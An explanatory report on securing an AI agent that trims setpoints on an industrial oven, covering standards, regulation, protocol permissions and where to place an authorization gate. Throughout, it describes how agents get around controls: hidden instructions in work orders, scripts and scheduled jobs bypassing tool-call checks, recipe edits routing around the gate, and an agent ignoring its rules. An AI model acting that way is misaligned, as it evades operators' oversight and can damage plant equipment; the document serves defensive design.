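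Zero trust means giving no user, program or device access merely because of where it sits on the network. CISA's April 2026 zero-trust guide, written with four other US government bodies, recommends checking access against identity, context and risk, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. The guide contains nothing specific to AI agents.

Their example of read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC closely resembles the oven's table. They say many older OT systems can't enforce modern access controls, so plants may need controls above the device. They also call emergency access non-negotiable, so the agent's authority levels must never stop an operator from taking over the oven.

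The May 2026 guidance on agents is the most restrictive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They also want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand. The guidance mainly covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governance in OT.

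Trimming an oven is arguably low-risk if the limits on the agent keep the worst result to some scrap. The agencies' advice to classify each action supports this view, but only if the plant honestly rates the risks of a bad sensor reading and a bad combination of settings. Someone could still reasonably say that no write to production equipment is low-risk.

None of the three documents creates a legal duty for a private factory. The December principles state that all actions under them are voluntary. The April guide offers recommendations, mainly to US government organizations, and the May guidance is general advice.

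### Whether the agent should write at all

The debate is mainly about whether a language model should control items such as the two setpoints. Nobody in it argues that the model should control the trip limit.

Some engineers and security specialists would let agents only read and advise. An agent may follow hidden instructions or make a mistake, but without write access it can't send the resulting change straight to a PLC. Operators who enter changes themselves also keep practising the skills they need when the AI fails. CISA and its partners worry that plants will lose those skills. Write access can also bring little benefit, because an operator can type a value such as 182.0 in a few seconds.

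An agent's advice can become control without anyone deciding that it should. If an operator enters every suggestion without thinking, the agent effectively runs the oven through the operator's login, which may permit 650.0 °C when a gate would refuse it. Operator review protects the oven only while the operator has time to judge each suggestion.

The time an operator needs to review an agent's proposals depends on the workload. A setpoint change affects the scrap figures after about half an hour, so an agent that waits for results can make at most 16 useful changes to one oven in an eight-hour shift. One operator can review 16 proposals properly, but ten ovens would produce 160, or one every three minutes, and careful judgement becomes unlikely.

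Supporters of bounded writes see no reason to make a person approve every two-degree change if a wrong setpoint can produce only a little scrap. Approvals would also take up attention that the operator needs for more serious requests. Most plants already let automatic control change valves thousands of times a day on the same reasoning.

The main objection is that people can misjudge which writes are "cheap and reversible". Scrap isn't reversible, small losses add up over a night, and the damaged timber in the RISE kiln simulation shows that harm can occur within preset limits. A write path also gives attackers a new target. If the gate has a bug, the agent may reach items that the plant rated "never". A plant that accepts bounded writes should therefore limit what the connection itself can reach, rather than rely on the gate alone.

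Operators may also have good reason not to use a language model at all. CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. A conventional program might adjust the oven from scrap counts and temperatures just as well, and engineers could test it far more completely. Using an agent is justified only if it can do something such a program can't, like make sense of shift notes, though hidden instructions can reach the agent through those same notes.

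Other practitioners think existing industrial security practice already covers agents. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones, known as conduits. On this view, the tool server is one more program on a conduit, with an account, a firewall rule and as few privileges as possible.

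The standards' supporters have some good arguments. *Zero Trust in OT*, a blog post by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, says that ISA, the professional society that helped develop the standards, published a paper in 2024 mapping them to zero-trust goals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organizations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks. A separate system for agents would add maintenance work and another possible point of failure.

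Zones and conduits would do a lot for the oven. They could keep its tool server away from every other PLC on the floor. What a basic firewall rule doesn't do is distinguish 182.0 °C from 650.0 °C when both arrive from a permitted program in a permitted protocol. CISA's zero-trust guide also contains the warning that "segmentation alone is not foolproof", since engineers can misconfigure networks or write overly permissive rules. (Some industrial firewalls can inspect individual registers and values. A plant that has set one up to check the agent's writes already has part of a gate, whatever it calls it.)

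For a single oven with an attentive operator, "propose" is a strong choice because it gives up little and needs no write path. Bounded writes become more attractive as the number of ovens grows, provided the plant can both build and maintain the gate. In either case, the plant should have its zones and conduits in place first, because they limit the damage when a rule is wrong.

### What binds a factory

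A plant must follow IEC 62443 only where a contract or regulator requires it. The standard's system requirements, in Part 3-3, define four security levels. At the lowest level, a control system must be able to enforce the permissions that the plant gives its human users. From the second level up, the same requirement extends to software processes and devices, which would include a tool server. A contract that names the standard but no security level may leave it unclear whether this requirement covers the agent.

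In the EU, new machinery will have to meet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*, and replaces the older Machinery Directive. Two of its essential requirements, in Annex III, bear directly on an agent:

- Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", concerns accidental or deliberate alteration of the software and data on which a machine's safe operation depends. It also requires that connecting another device, including a remote one, does not create a hazard.
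- Section 1.2.1, "Safety and reliability of control systems", requires control systems that prevent hazardous situations, including those that foreseeable malicious interference could cause.

These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, but a factory that alters a machine can also come under the rules. According to a summary by iTeh Standards, a substantial physical or digital modification that affects safety requires a new conformity assessment. Letting an agent trim two setpoints beneath an independent trip probably doesn't affect safety in that sense. Giving it access to the trip limit might, so the plant should ask the oven's manufacturer first.

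The regulation also requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, according to a European Parliament summary. The oven's agent performs no safety function at the levels in the table, which is another reason to keep it at those levels.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI and moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. The technical duties for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply to machinery directly, and lawmakers will write the main ones into the Machinery Regulation instead, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

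The Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Annex III does not list ovens that cure coated parts, but it does list safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a similar agent with a safety role at a city's heating plant could fall under the Act.

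## Separating read access from write access

The oven's agent needs to read many tags but write to only two, so a shared login that grants read and write access together won't work. If the login covered every tag the agent needs to read, the agent could also change the line mode and light the burner. If it covered only the two setpoints, the agent couldn't read enough data to choose good values for them.

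Broad read access is most useful for diagnosis. If the temperature sensor has drifted 6 °C low, the setpoint and the measured temperature still agree, so an agent that sees only those two values cannot detect the error. But the burner valve will be slightly further open than usual for that reading. An agent that can read the valve position and its history might notice this, and it doesn't need write access to either.

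*Securing agentic AI in OT authentication and authorization for factory agents* (Manditereza, 2026) describes a maintenance agent with the same needs. The agent reads a machining line's vibration, temperature, power use, production counts and production schedule, but it may send out only a health assessment and requests for work orders. Manditereza works for HiveMQ, which sells message-broker software that enforces such rules, but the argument doesn't depend on the product.

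Separate grants also let the plant stop an agent from acting while leaving its read access in place. In *Securing Agent Access to the UNS Guardrails for Autonomous Actions*, Manditereza suggests restricting a misbehaving agent to read access while people investigate.

### Five ways to separate them

A plant can separate read access from write access in five ways, listed from strongest to weakest: one-way data transfer, separate tool servers with separate credentials, permissions in the protocol or device, a tool server without write tools, or an instruction in the agent's prompt.

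One-way transfer hardware, often called a data diode, sends data out of the plant network and can't carry anything back. In a common design, a fibre runs from a light source on the plant side to a receiver on the outside, and no fibre runs the other way. An agent on the outside therefore can't write to the PLC through it. CISA and its partners prefer that data be pushed out of the plant network, and one-way transfer is the strictest way to do this.

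The drawback of the diode is that the agent can't request data, because a read request is itself a message into the plant. The agent sees only what engineers chose to send. If they left out the valve position, the agent can't see it until someone changes the export. A plant that wants bounded writes can still send readings out through the diode and route writes through a separate, narrow path with a gate.

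A second connection, such as a supplier's modem or a maintenance laptop plugged into both networks, bypasses a data diode. A firewall that permits only outgoing connections is weaker than a diode because replies come back over those connections and an administrator can change the rule.

With separate tool servers, one program reads and another writes. The read server's account can read many tags but write none, while the write server's account can write the two setpoints. An outsider who steals the read server's password still can't use it to change the oven's setpoints. The separation fails if both passwords are on a computer that the agent can search, or if someone gave the read server an administrator's account to get it working. It also doesn't stop hidden instructions from reaching the model through the read server and producing a call to the write server, although that call can change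 only the two setpoints.

An OPC UA server or a PLC can itself reject a write, regardless of which program sent it. Separate credentials for reading and writing help only if the server or PLC gives them different rights. But if the plant has one tool server with one account, that account needs every right that any of the server's tools needs. Permissive defaults or a second protocol can make device permissions ineffective. For example, a PLC that checks users over OPC UA may also accept Modbus requests from anyone who can reach it over the network.

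Leaving write tools out of the tool server is simpler. The model can't call tools that the server doesn't list. But a change to the configuration file can restore them, and an agent with a command line, like those that Zhou and colleagues tested, can write to controllers without them.

An instruction such as "never write to the controller" is the weakest safeguard because it works only if the model follows it, and PocketOS's agent didn't follow its rules. The instruction is still worth including because an agent told its limits should make fewer requests that the access controls have to block.

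### Modbus function codes

Every Modbus request contains a function code, a number that specifies the kind of action the device should perform. The data access codes below are from the Modbus Organization's *MODBUS APPLICATION PROTOCOL SPECIFICATION V1.1b3* (2012).

| Code | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Read single bits | Read |
| 3, 4 | Read registers | Read |
| 20, 24 | Read a file record or a queue | Read |
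| 5, 15 | Write one bit or several | Write |
| 6, 16 | Write one register or several | Write |
| 22 | Change selected bits in a register | Write |
| 21 | Write a file record | Write |
| 23 | Write some registers and read others | Both |

Modbus function code 23 writes and reads registers in a single request, so a filter can misclassify it. On one series of Hitachi devices, the device writes first, then reads, and its normal reply contains only the registers it read. A monitor that classifies traffic by the replies would count this as a read, even if the request had just changed an oven's setpoint.

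After writing a value such as 1820, it is safer to confirm it with a separate read than to write it and read it back in one step with Modbus function code 23. According to the manual for a WAGO device, the results of code 23 are undefined if the registers being read and written overlap, so the confirmation could be meaningless.

Blocking the known write codes leaves gaps. The specification lets manufacturers define their own codes from 65 to 72 and from 100 to 110. According to LabJack's *protocol details direct modbus tcp*, the company's devices use a custom code 76, which is outside both ranges and can combine many reads and writes in one packet. A filter that blocked every standard write code and both custom ranges would still let code 76 through. A filter for the oven's read server should permit only codes 1 to 4.

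Modbus also sorts data into four tables, two of which, discrete inputs and input registers, are read-only. This may not protect the underlying data, because the specification allows a device to map all four tables to the same memory and describes this as very common. The agent might read a value from a read-only input register while a writable holding register points to the same place. Only the device's register map shows whether its tables overlap in this way.

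The basic Modbus protocol has no field for a user name, so a PLC can distinguish the read server from the write server only by network address. Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* lists a separate Modbus Security protocol that adds encryption and certificates for both sides. The PLC and the tool server both have to support it.

### OPC UA permissions and roles

OPC UA gives each variable an access level, which the OPC Foundation's *8.57 AccessLevelType* defines as a set of bits. Separate bits control reading the current value, writing it, reading its history and writing its history.

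The server can then grant permissions to roles, and a user or program receives one or more roles when it connects. The OPC Foundation's *8.55 PermissionType* gives each permission its own bit. For the oven's agent, these matter most:

| Permission | Value of its bit | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Browse | 1 | Yes |
| Write role permissions | 8 | Never |
| Read | 32 | Yes |
| Write | 64 | The two setpoints only |
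| Read history | 128 | Yes |
| Insert, modify or delete history | 256, 512, 1024 | Never |
| Call a method | 4096 | No, unless an engineer has checked the method |

The measured temperature therefore gets 1 + 32 + 128 = 161. Each setpoint also needs the write bit, so it gets 161 + 64 = 225. Both values leave out permission to change role permissions, which would let the agent grant itself every other permission, and permission to delete history, which would let it erase the temperatures recorded after its own mistakes.

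The standard also suggests ready-made roles. According to the OPC Foundation, an Observer can browse and read live and past data, and an Operator can also write some live data and call some methods. At the oven, the Operator role probably includes write access to the line mode, so it doesn't suit the agent even though the agent's job resembles an operator's. The plant should give the read server the Observer role and create a new role for the write server, with write permission on two variables. The OPC Foundation gives examples that restrict a role to named users and a single client application, so the plant can restrict the new role to the write server.

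All of this depends on server support, and according to the OPC Foundation, servers may implement all, part or none of the role system. In the toolkit described in OPC Labs' *OPC Studio User's Guide and Reference*, new variables are readable and writable by default. A developer who forgets to change this setting publishes a tag that clients can write to, unless another check blocks them.

### MQTT topics

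In MQTT, programs exchange messages through a server called a broker. Each message has a topic. A program subscribes to a topic to receive its messages and publishes to the topic to send one. Permission to subscribe is the read right, and permission to publish is roughly the write right.

Publishing to a topic is only roughly equivalent to a write, because the message changes a machine only when another program receives it and acts on it. Plant staff therefore need to know which programs subscribe to a topic before they can judge how dangerous it is to publish there.

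The oven's agent might have these rules, where `+` stands for any single level of the topic and `#` for everything below:

```text
allow subscribe  plant/line1/oven/+
allow publish    plant/line1/oven/setpoint/proposed
deny  publish    plant/line1/oven/command/#
```

The agent can propose 182.0 °C on one topic, and a separate program with its own identity decides whether to publish it on the live command topic. Under default deny, the explicit denial in the last line has no effect today, but it matters if someone later adds an allow rule that is too broad. Manditereza explains that in HiveMQ's broker, an explicit denial takes precedence over an allow rule.

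Wildcards need more care in publish rules than in subscribe rules. Manditereza advises against any wildcard in publishing, but his table of example roles gives an energy agent a publish pattern with wildcards for site, area and line. Read literally, this pattern would let the agent change heating and ventilation setpoints at every site.

An MQTT broker can also store a message that the publisher marks as retained and deliver it to programs that subscribe later. A retained command from the night shift could reach the oven's controller when it reconnects in the morning, after conditions have changed.

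### Siemens and Rockwell settings

The "Permit access with PUT/GET" setting on Siemens S7 controllers enables both reads (GET) and writes (PUT), so a plant that turns it on for a monitoring tool also opens the controller to writes. The older S7 protocol has no authentication of its own, according to the documentation for Industrial-AIOps, an open-source tool server. Any program that can reach the controller over the network can therefore write to it once the setting is on. OPC UA is a better route for a read-only server if the controller offers it.

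Both makers also let engineers set access for individual tags. Siemens' engineering software has one checkbox that lets operator screens and OPC UA clients access a variable and another that lets them write to it. Rockwell's has an External Access property, which engineers set to Read/Write, Read Only or None.

These settings don't distinguish between outside programs, so making the oven's line mode read-only would stop both the agent and the operator's touchscreen from changing it. The settings work best for values that no outside program should write, such as the measured temperature or a burner start that the operator triggers from a wired button.

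Many controllers have a key switch on the front. On Rockwell's Logix controllers, turning it to Run blocks program edits and remote mode changes but still allows ordinary tag writes, because operators need to change setpoints from their screens while the line is running. Passwords that protect program blocks keep people from reading or editing the code, but they also don't make the values the code uses read-only.

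The key should still be in Run, because that helps keep the agent away from the controller program. Models and firmware differ, so the plant should test the rest on a spare controller:

1. Turn the key to Run and switch on program protection.
2. Log in with the read server's account and try to write a harmless spare tag.
3. Repeat the attempt over every protocol that the controller answers.

If any write succeeds, the read server's access isn't read-only.

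### Reads that have effects

Reading can disturb a controller because it takes communication time, and old controllers have little to spare. Industrial-AIOps includes a scanning mode for 1990s controllers that contacts one device at a time and makes at most five connections a second, because even a correct identification request can put these controllers at risk.

An agent can create this load by accident. If it reads 40 of the oven's tags one by one every second, the PLC must answer 40 requests a second. The oven's temperature changes over minutes, so one combined request every ten seconds would work just as well and cut the requests by a factor of 400. Better still, the agent can read a copy from the SCADA system or the historian, the database of past readings. The read right should include a rate limit that the tool server enforces.

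Some read operations also change state on the PLC. The documentation for *wago-plc-mcp-server*, a tool server for WAGO's PLCs, describes watchlists, which are lists of values that a PLC keeps ready for repeated reading. Creating a watchlist stores it on the PLC, and each read restarts its expiry timer. Reading ten values from 15 PLCs takes 15 requests per round with watchlists, compared with 150 separate connections without them. But a plant that classifies tools by whether they change anything has to count `create_watchlist` as a small write.

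Method calls are harder to classify as reads or writes, because a method can do anything its programmer wrote. One called `GetRecipe` might only return the recipe's values, or it might load the recipe into the PLC first. In OPC UA, the permission to call a method is separate from the permission to write a value, so a client with no write permission could still change the PLC's recipe by calling `GetRecipe`. An engineer should read the method's code or documentation before giving the agent permission to call it.

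The same problem can occur within a single tool. The WAGO server has one tool, `invoke_method`, that takes a method name as an argument. An agent can use it to synchronize a clock, but also to reboot a controller or start a firmware update. A rule that permits or refuses the whole tool can't separate these actions, so the rule has to check the method name as well.

### Writes that reach the machine later

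Industrial-AIOps classes its tool for adding data to a historian as low risk because it changes nothing in the plant. That is right if people only view the data. But if a program uses overnight temperatures from the historian to calculate an oven's starting setpoint for the morning, a false reading would produce a wrong setpoint a few hours later.

An agent that can edit the recipe store may be able to change a setpoint without writing to the PLC. Suppose a plant blocks the agent from writing any temperature above 190.0 °C to the PLC, but the agent's database account can edit recipes. The agent can't write 195.0 °C to the PLC, but it may be able to enter that value in a recipe.

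1. At 14:00 the agent changes the recipe's temperature from 180.0 to 195.0 °C. The oven stays at 180.0 °C, and nothing looks wrong.
2. At 06:00 the next day, the line loads the recipe.
3. The recipe system writes 195.0 °C to the PLC with its own login, which the PLC accepts.
4. The parts overbake, and the PLC's log names the recipe system as the source.

The gate on the agent's writes never received a request. Engineers can find routes that bypass the gate by starting from each place where the agent can store data and following the data until it reaches a machine or a person who makes a decision. If it reaches a machine, the plant should require the same authority for writing to that place as for writing to the tag at the end of the route. The oven's agent should have a database account that can read recipes but can't change them or run stored procedures.

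A person usually decides whether to act on a work order. For example, Manditereza's maintenance agent can request one, and a planner can reject it. But if the plant's software automatically stops the line in response to certain work orders, an agent that can request those orders can also stop the line.

### What public tool servers allow by default

The default settings of a third-party tool server can determine whether an agent has write access on the day a plant installs it. The four servers below are free to download, and their documentation describes very different defaults.

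| Tool server | Can the agent call write tools after installation? | What a write needs |
|---|---|---|
| *plctap* 0.6.2 | No | A setting, `PLCTAP_ALLOW_WRITE=true` |
| Industrial-AIOps 0.36.0 | Yes, but they only preview the change | A request to apply the change, and a recorded approver |
| *wago-plc-mcp-server* 2.1.1 | Yes | The same key as a read |
| *Modbus MCP Server* 0.4.0 | Yes | Nothing beyond what a read needs |

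*plctap* has the safest default of the four, since the model isn't given its write tools until someone changes a setting. But that one setting enables writing over six protocols, along with a tool that sends raw messages, so turning it on to let the agent change one setpoint would grant far more access than the oven needs. The IndustriConnect servers have a comparable setting.

Ten of the 206 tools in Industrial-AIOps can write to devices. By default, these ten only show the current value and the value they would write. By design, the agent's account and permissions determine who may write, so the preview is not access control. Its Modbus support has no write functions, though, and Industrial-AIOps rejects every write to a device that the plant has marked as a safety system. Its developers say they haven't yet verified any protocol on real plant equipment.

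The WAGO server can't access the control program's values, so it couldn't change the oven's setpoint. It can change network settings, enable remote login and reboot the controller, and a reboot during production could do more damage than a wrong setpoint. According to the documentation, the assistant will ask for confirmation before it writes. But the listed write tools don't require proof that anyone confirmed, so this protection depends on the assistant's behaviour, much like an instruction in a prompt. The server logs every write with part of the key that authorized it.

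*Modbus MCP Server* provides both a read tool and a write tool. Its documentation describes no way to disable writing, and authentication is optional. The write tool takes the device's network address as an argument, so the agent can write to any Modbus device the computer can reach. The server labels this tool as able to write, but the label helps only if the client acts on it. By default, the server accepts connections only from the same computer, which limits outsiders but not the agent. This may be fine on a test bench, but the oven's plant would have to put all of its protection outside the server.

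Defaults can change between versions, so the plant should list the tools again after every update. For the oven, engineers could use *plctap* for reading, with writes left off, and build a small server for the two setpoints. That server needs only two tools, with the PLC's address and the two tags fixed in its configuration, so the agent supplies only a number.

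## Where to put the gate

A setpoint change passes through several programs and devices between the language model and the burner valve, and a plant can check it at any of them. A check near the model can take the agent's reasons into account, but the agent may be able to bypass it. Checks near the PLC are harder to bypass, but they can use little more than an address and a number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in business software and recommends checking in several places, because no single place offers both context and control.

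| Place | Information available there | Information missing | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The task, the conversation, the tool and its arguments | The raw register, and the process state unless the agent has read it | Any code the agent runs, or a change to the program's settings |
| The tool server | The tool, the tag's meaning, the unit and the raw register | The task, and often which agent is calling | Another tool server, or a direct connection to the PLC |
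| A separate gateway or message broker | The tag, the value, the process state, and the agent and task if the request carries them | Where the agent got the number | Any network route to the PLC that avoids it |
| A protocol-aware firewall | Network addresses, function code, raw register and raw value | The agent, the task, the tag's meaning and usually the process state | A modem, a second network port, or a SCADA system that the firewall trusts |
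| The controller | The raw value and the process state at that moment | The agent and the task | A changed controller program, or a later write from a recipe |

### Inside the agent's own program

The software around the model can check each tool call before sending it. This is the only place where a check could use the fact that the agent copied 195.0 °C from last winter's shift note.

Many checks at this point are only instructions to the model. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 14 policy layers in commercial products, and five of them depend on the model obeying written rules, which hidden text in a work order can contradict. Models also vary widely in how well they resist attacks. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, gave 15 models eight attack scenarios. The fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the scenarios, and the most expensive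 model refused only half.

A check written in code is stronger, but it still runs on the same computer as the agent. An agent that can run commands can use a script to open its own connection to the PLC, which bypasses the check. It may also be able to edit the check's settings.

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. By their analysis, the permission check built into an agent's program covers five of them. It misses background processes that outlive the tool call and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. The oven's agent could schedule a script for 03:00 that writes 2050 to the setpoint register, and at 03:00 there would be no tool call to check. (Their experiments covered four of the 15 routes, so the rest depends on reasoning about the designs.)

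A check here is still worth having as a filter, since it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the gate.

### In the tool server

The oven's small two-tool server is a good place for a range check. It already converts 182.0 °C to 1820 and maps the value to its register, so the check is easy to add.

But the same program would then both convert the value and check it. If the server approves 182.0 and a bug then multiplies it by 100 instead of 10, the PLC receives 18200, which means 1820.0 °C. A separate gate would check the converted number. Agent software also often starts its tool servers on the same computer as the agent, where an agent with command-line access may be able to read the PLC's password from a configuration file.

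Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, put a shared layer around its own MCP servers, which handle office and software tools. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that the company didn't rely on controls in the agent's program because those controls behave differently across programs and users can turn them off. Each tool gets one of four risk levels, and the layer blocks a disabled tool before its code runs. The settings they describe apply to whole tools, so a tool that writes to an oven would also need a check on the value it writes.

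### In a separate gateway or message broker

A separate gateway runs on a computer where the agent has no account. The agent therefore cannot access the rules, the PLC's password or the log, and the gateway can read the process state directly. This is the best place for the oven's main gate.

The gateway has no access to the agent's reason for requesting a value. A request for 184.0 °C is identical whether the agent calculated it from scrap counts or copied it from a planted work order. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar case, in which a calendar invitation contains hidden instructions for an agent to email salary data to an outside address. A gateway at the email service receives a valid credential and an external recipient, so without more information it must either block all external mail or let this message through. Harmful writes are easier to limit at the oven because the gate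 can restrict the number itself. It would reject a planted 210.0 °C but allow the planted 184.0 °C, which would cause some scrap.

An MQTT broker can restrict who publishes to a command topic, but ordinary topic permissions don't check the value in the message. The program that forwards the agent's proposals to that topic must therefore check them, which makes it the gate. The broker must block anything else acting for the agent from publishing commands.

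### In a protocol-aware firewall

An ordinary firewall checks addresses and ports. A protocol-aware firewall also decodes the industrial message, so for Modbus it can check the function code, the register and the value.

In *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, Medam and Quinelato (2026) explain that an identity check at the network boundary controls who gets in but can't then distinguish a read from a write, and that some old PLCs accept Modbus commands from any sender. Their method therefore adds a second rule, on the protocol function, wherever a security goal concerns physical action. They worked through their examples on paper and did not test them.

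Suppose the oven's temperature setpoint is in register 100. The firewall could let the gate write that register with function code 6, provided the value is between 1700 and 1900. A bug in the gate then couldn't send 6500. Such a rule has several weaknesses:

- It depends on the register map. If an engineer moves the setpoint to register 120, the rule protects the wrong register.
- A request with function code 16 that starts at register 100 and covers two registers also changes register 101, so the firewall has to check the whole span or allow only code 6.
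- It can't read an encrypted OPC UA session. To do so, the device would have to end the session and open a new one with its own credentials, which makes it a gateway.
- Many firewalls drop a forbidden message without replying. The agent then gets a timeout instead of a reason, and may try again.

The firewall works best as a backstop behind the gate, with wider limits that rarely need to change.

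### At the controller

The PLC's program can compare a requested value with the sensor readings in the same scan, so almost nothing can change between checking the value and using it. But the program usually can't tell which agent or task is behind the request, and older PLCs can't verify credentials at all. Checks in the PLC still matter as a last layer, but they can't replace the gate.

The PLC must refuse the agent's writes unless they come through the gate. Otherwise, the agent can bypass the gate. Kodathala saw this kind of bypass with two agent programs that had access to an external gateway but kept their built-in command, file and web tools. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway.

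Kodathala proposes three remedies, from weakest to strongest: a program that looks for overlapping tools in the agent's configuration, a network whose only way out is the gateway, and credentials that exist only on the gateway. Toyoda and colleagues tested closing the network. With only a gateway in place, two direct network connections went through unchecked. Both failed when outbound traffic was blocked.

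At the oven, the plant can do the following:

1. Keep the PLC's write credentials on the gate and nowhere else that the agent can reach.
2. Put the agent's computer on a network that leads only to the gate and the read server.
3. Put the PLC behind its own firewall port, which admits writes only from the gate, the operator's screen and, during maintenance, the engineering workstation.
4. Turn off every controller protocol that the line doesn't use.

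The exception for the operator's screen could still let the agent write to the PLC through SCADA tags. The agent's SCADA account should therefore be read-only, or its SCADA writes should also pass through the gate.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agent has found a run of underbaked parts and asks for 182.0 °C. The tool server sends the gate a request to write 1820 to register 100 of the oven's PLC, along with a signed token that identifies the agent.

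1. The gate authenticates the request. It checks the tool server's certificate, then the token's signature, expiry time and task.
2. It translates the register. Its own table lists register 100 on this PLC as the first oven's temperature setpoint, in tenths of a degree, so 1820 means 182.0 °C. If the request says that the agent meant the second oven, the gate refuses it. It also refuses any register that isn't in the table.
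3. It fetches the process state from the PLC: automatic mode, a setpoint of 180.0 °C and a measured 180.1 °C, each with the time of the reading. It doesn't take these from the agent, whose copies could be old or false.
4. It asks the policy engine, which returns permit. Many engines accept such facts alongside the request. *OpenKedge* (2026), for example, passes the current system state to the policy language Cedar, so that a rule can refuse an agent's change when a person has recently changed the same item.
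5. It logs the decision and then writes 1820. It builds a new Modbus message from the fields it has checked, so nothing unchecked travels with them. If it can't write to the log, it doesn't write to the PLC.
6. It reads the setpoint back, logs the result and tells the agent that the PLC has stored 182.0 °C.

This reply confirms only the stored value, so the agent still has to watch the measured temperature.

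If the agent had asked for 195.0 °C, a useful refusal would include the maximum allowed with approval (190.0 °C), the current setpoint (still 180.0 °C), and a note that repeating the request won't help. Toyoda and colleagues mention a published attack that extracts information from refusals, so giving detailed reasons carries a risk. But the oven's limits are hardly secret, and vague refusals would encourage the agent to guess. The gate can instead count refusals and alert someone after several in a row.

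An operator could switch the line to manual between steps 3 and 5. That gap is normally a fraction of a second, but it could last minutes if the request waits for a person's approval. In that case, the gate should repeat steps 3 and 4 just before it writes.

### Tying a request to an agent, a person and a task

Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer, Joe, whose background agents close thousands of work tickets in an afternoon. The ticket system records every change as Joe's, so nobody can easily tell the agents' changes from his own afterwards. If the oven's agent used the process engineer's login, the plant would have the same problem, and the agent would also inherit the engineer's right to change the line mode.

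Cloudflare keeps the person's login and adds a label for the agent's session, so there is no second set of permissions to manage. For the oven, it is safer to give the agent its own identity, record the person it acts for, and allow only actions that both are permitted to take.

MCP doesn't provide all of this. According to Surapani and colleagues, its authorization scheme covers the connection between client and server, and the token doesn't carry the person behind the request. The plant's login system could issue a token like this one:

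```json
{"agent": "oven-trimmer-1",
 "acting_for": "process-engineer-07",
 "task": "reduce-scrap-batch-4471",
 "may_write": ["oven1.temperature_setpoint",
               "oven1.belt_speed_setpoint"],
 "expires": "2026-10-07T02:15:00Z"}
```

The login system signs the token, so the agent can't change it without breaking the signature. If each token lasts 15 minutes, a thief can use a stolen one for at most 15 minutes, and only through the gate. The gate can also tie each token to the tool server's certificate, so a stolen copy won't work on another computer.

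A token can remain valid after its task ends. If batch 4471 finishes at 02:05, the token still works for another ten minutes. The gate can reject writes during that time by also checking in the production system whether the batch is still running.

It is harder to say whom the agent acts for overnight, when nobody is giving it instructions. Kodathala's gateway ties each tool call to a recent signed user message. The signature covers the user, the session, the message, a single-use number and the time, and by default the gateway rejects messages more than 300 seconds old. This suits an operator who is talking to the agent. For a night run, the process engineer could sign a standing task, such as making small adjustments to one oven until 06:00, and the login system could issue short-lived tokens for that task. The task should be narrow because the engineer hasn't considered each write.

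Identity checks don't constrain a hidden instruction that acts with the user's authority, as Kodathala acknowledges. If the agent reads a malicious work order during the engineer's task, its request still carries a valid token, and only the limits on the value being written can stop it.

A token shouldn't pass from one agent to another either. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of engineering agents in which each one needs authority for its own actions, and permission to edit a drawing doesn't become permission to run a simulation. If the oven's agent asks a scheduling agent for help, the scheduling agent shouldn't be able to use the oven agent's token to change the temperature.

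### Decision times and scan times

Policy engines are fast enough for an agent, but some are far too slow for a control loop. The published times come from very different arrangements:

- Kodathala measured a small set of rules inside the gateway program.
- *ARACDE* (2026) used Cedar to control access to databases.
- *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) tested an engine that reads its rules in sequence, with the matching rule placed last.
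- *Before the Tool Call* (2026) compared a cloud service with a local program that has to start up for each request.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Decision inside the gateway program | At most 0.03 ms |
| Cedar with one rule | About 0.48 ms |
| Cedar with ten or more rules | About 1.6 ms |
| Sequential engine, 1,000 rules | 3.1 ms (median) |
| Sequential engine, 5,000 rules | 17.2 ms (median) |
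| Cloud service, without network travel | 53 ms (median) |
| Local program that starts for each request | 174 ms (median) |
| One response from a language model, in Kodathala's tests | 1.1 to 12.5 seconds |

The slowest of these decisions takes less than a fifth of a second, while the agent spends at least a second on each response and the oven takes minutes to warm. The oven needs perhaps a dozen rules, so the plant can choose a policy engine for its clarity and reliability rather than its speed. The whole request takes longer than the decision because the gate must also read from and write to the PLC.

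In a control loop with a 10 ms scan, however, a 174 ms decision would hold up the burner valve for more than 17 scans. The loop also has to cope with the slowest decisions. With 5,000 rules, the sequential engine took about 108 ms or more for one request in twenty. If every valve movement needed permission, a busy or broken gate would leave the PLC unable to control the temperature.

The gate should therefore check the setpoint and leave control of the valve to the PLC. If no decision arrives within a fixed time, say one second, the gate should refuse the request. It can also enforce a rate limit instead of relying on the agent to follow one. Zhou and colleagues, for example, told their test agents to send at most ten protocol operations a second, and a gate could enforce that limit.

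### When the gate stops

If the gate fails and refuses every write, the oven keeps running at its last accepted settings, as it does after a single refused write. If those settings are 180.0 °C and 2.0 m/min, the plant loses only the agent's adjustments.

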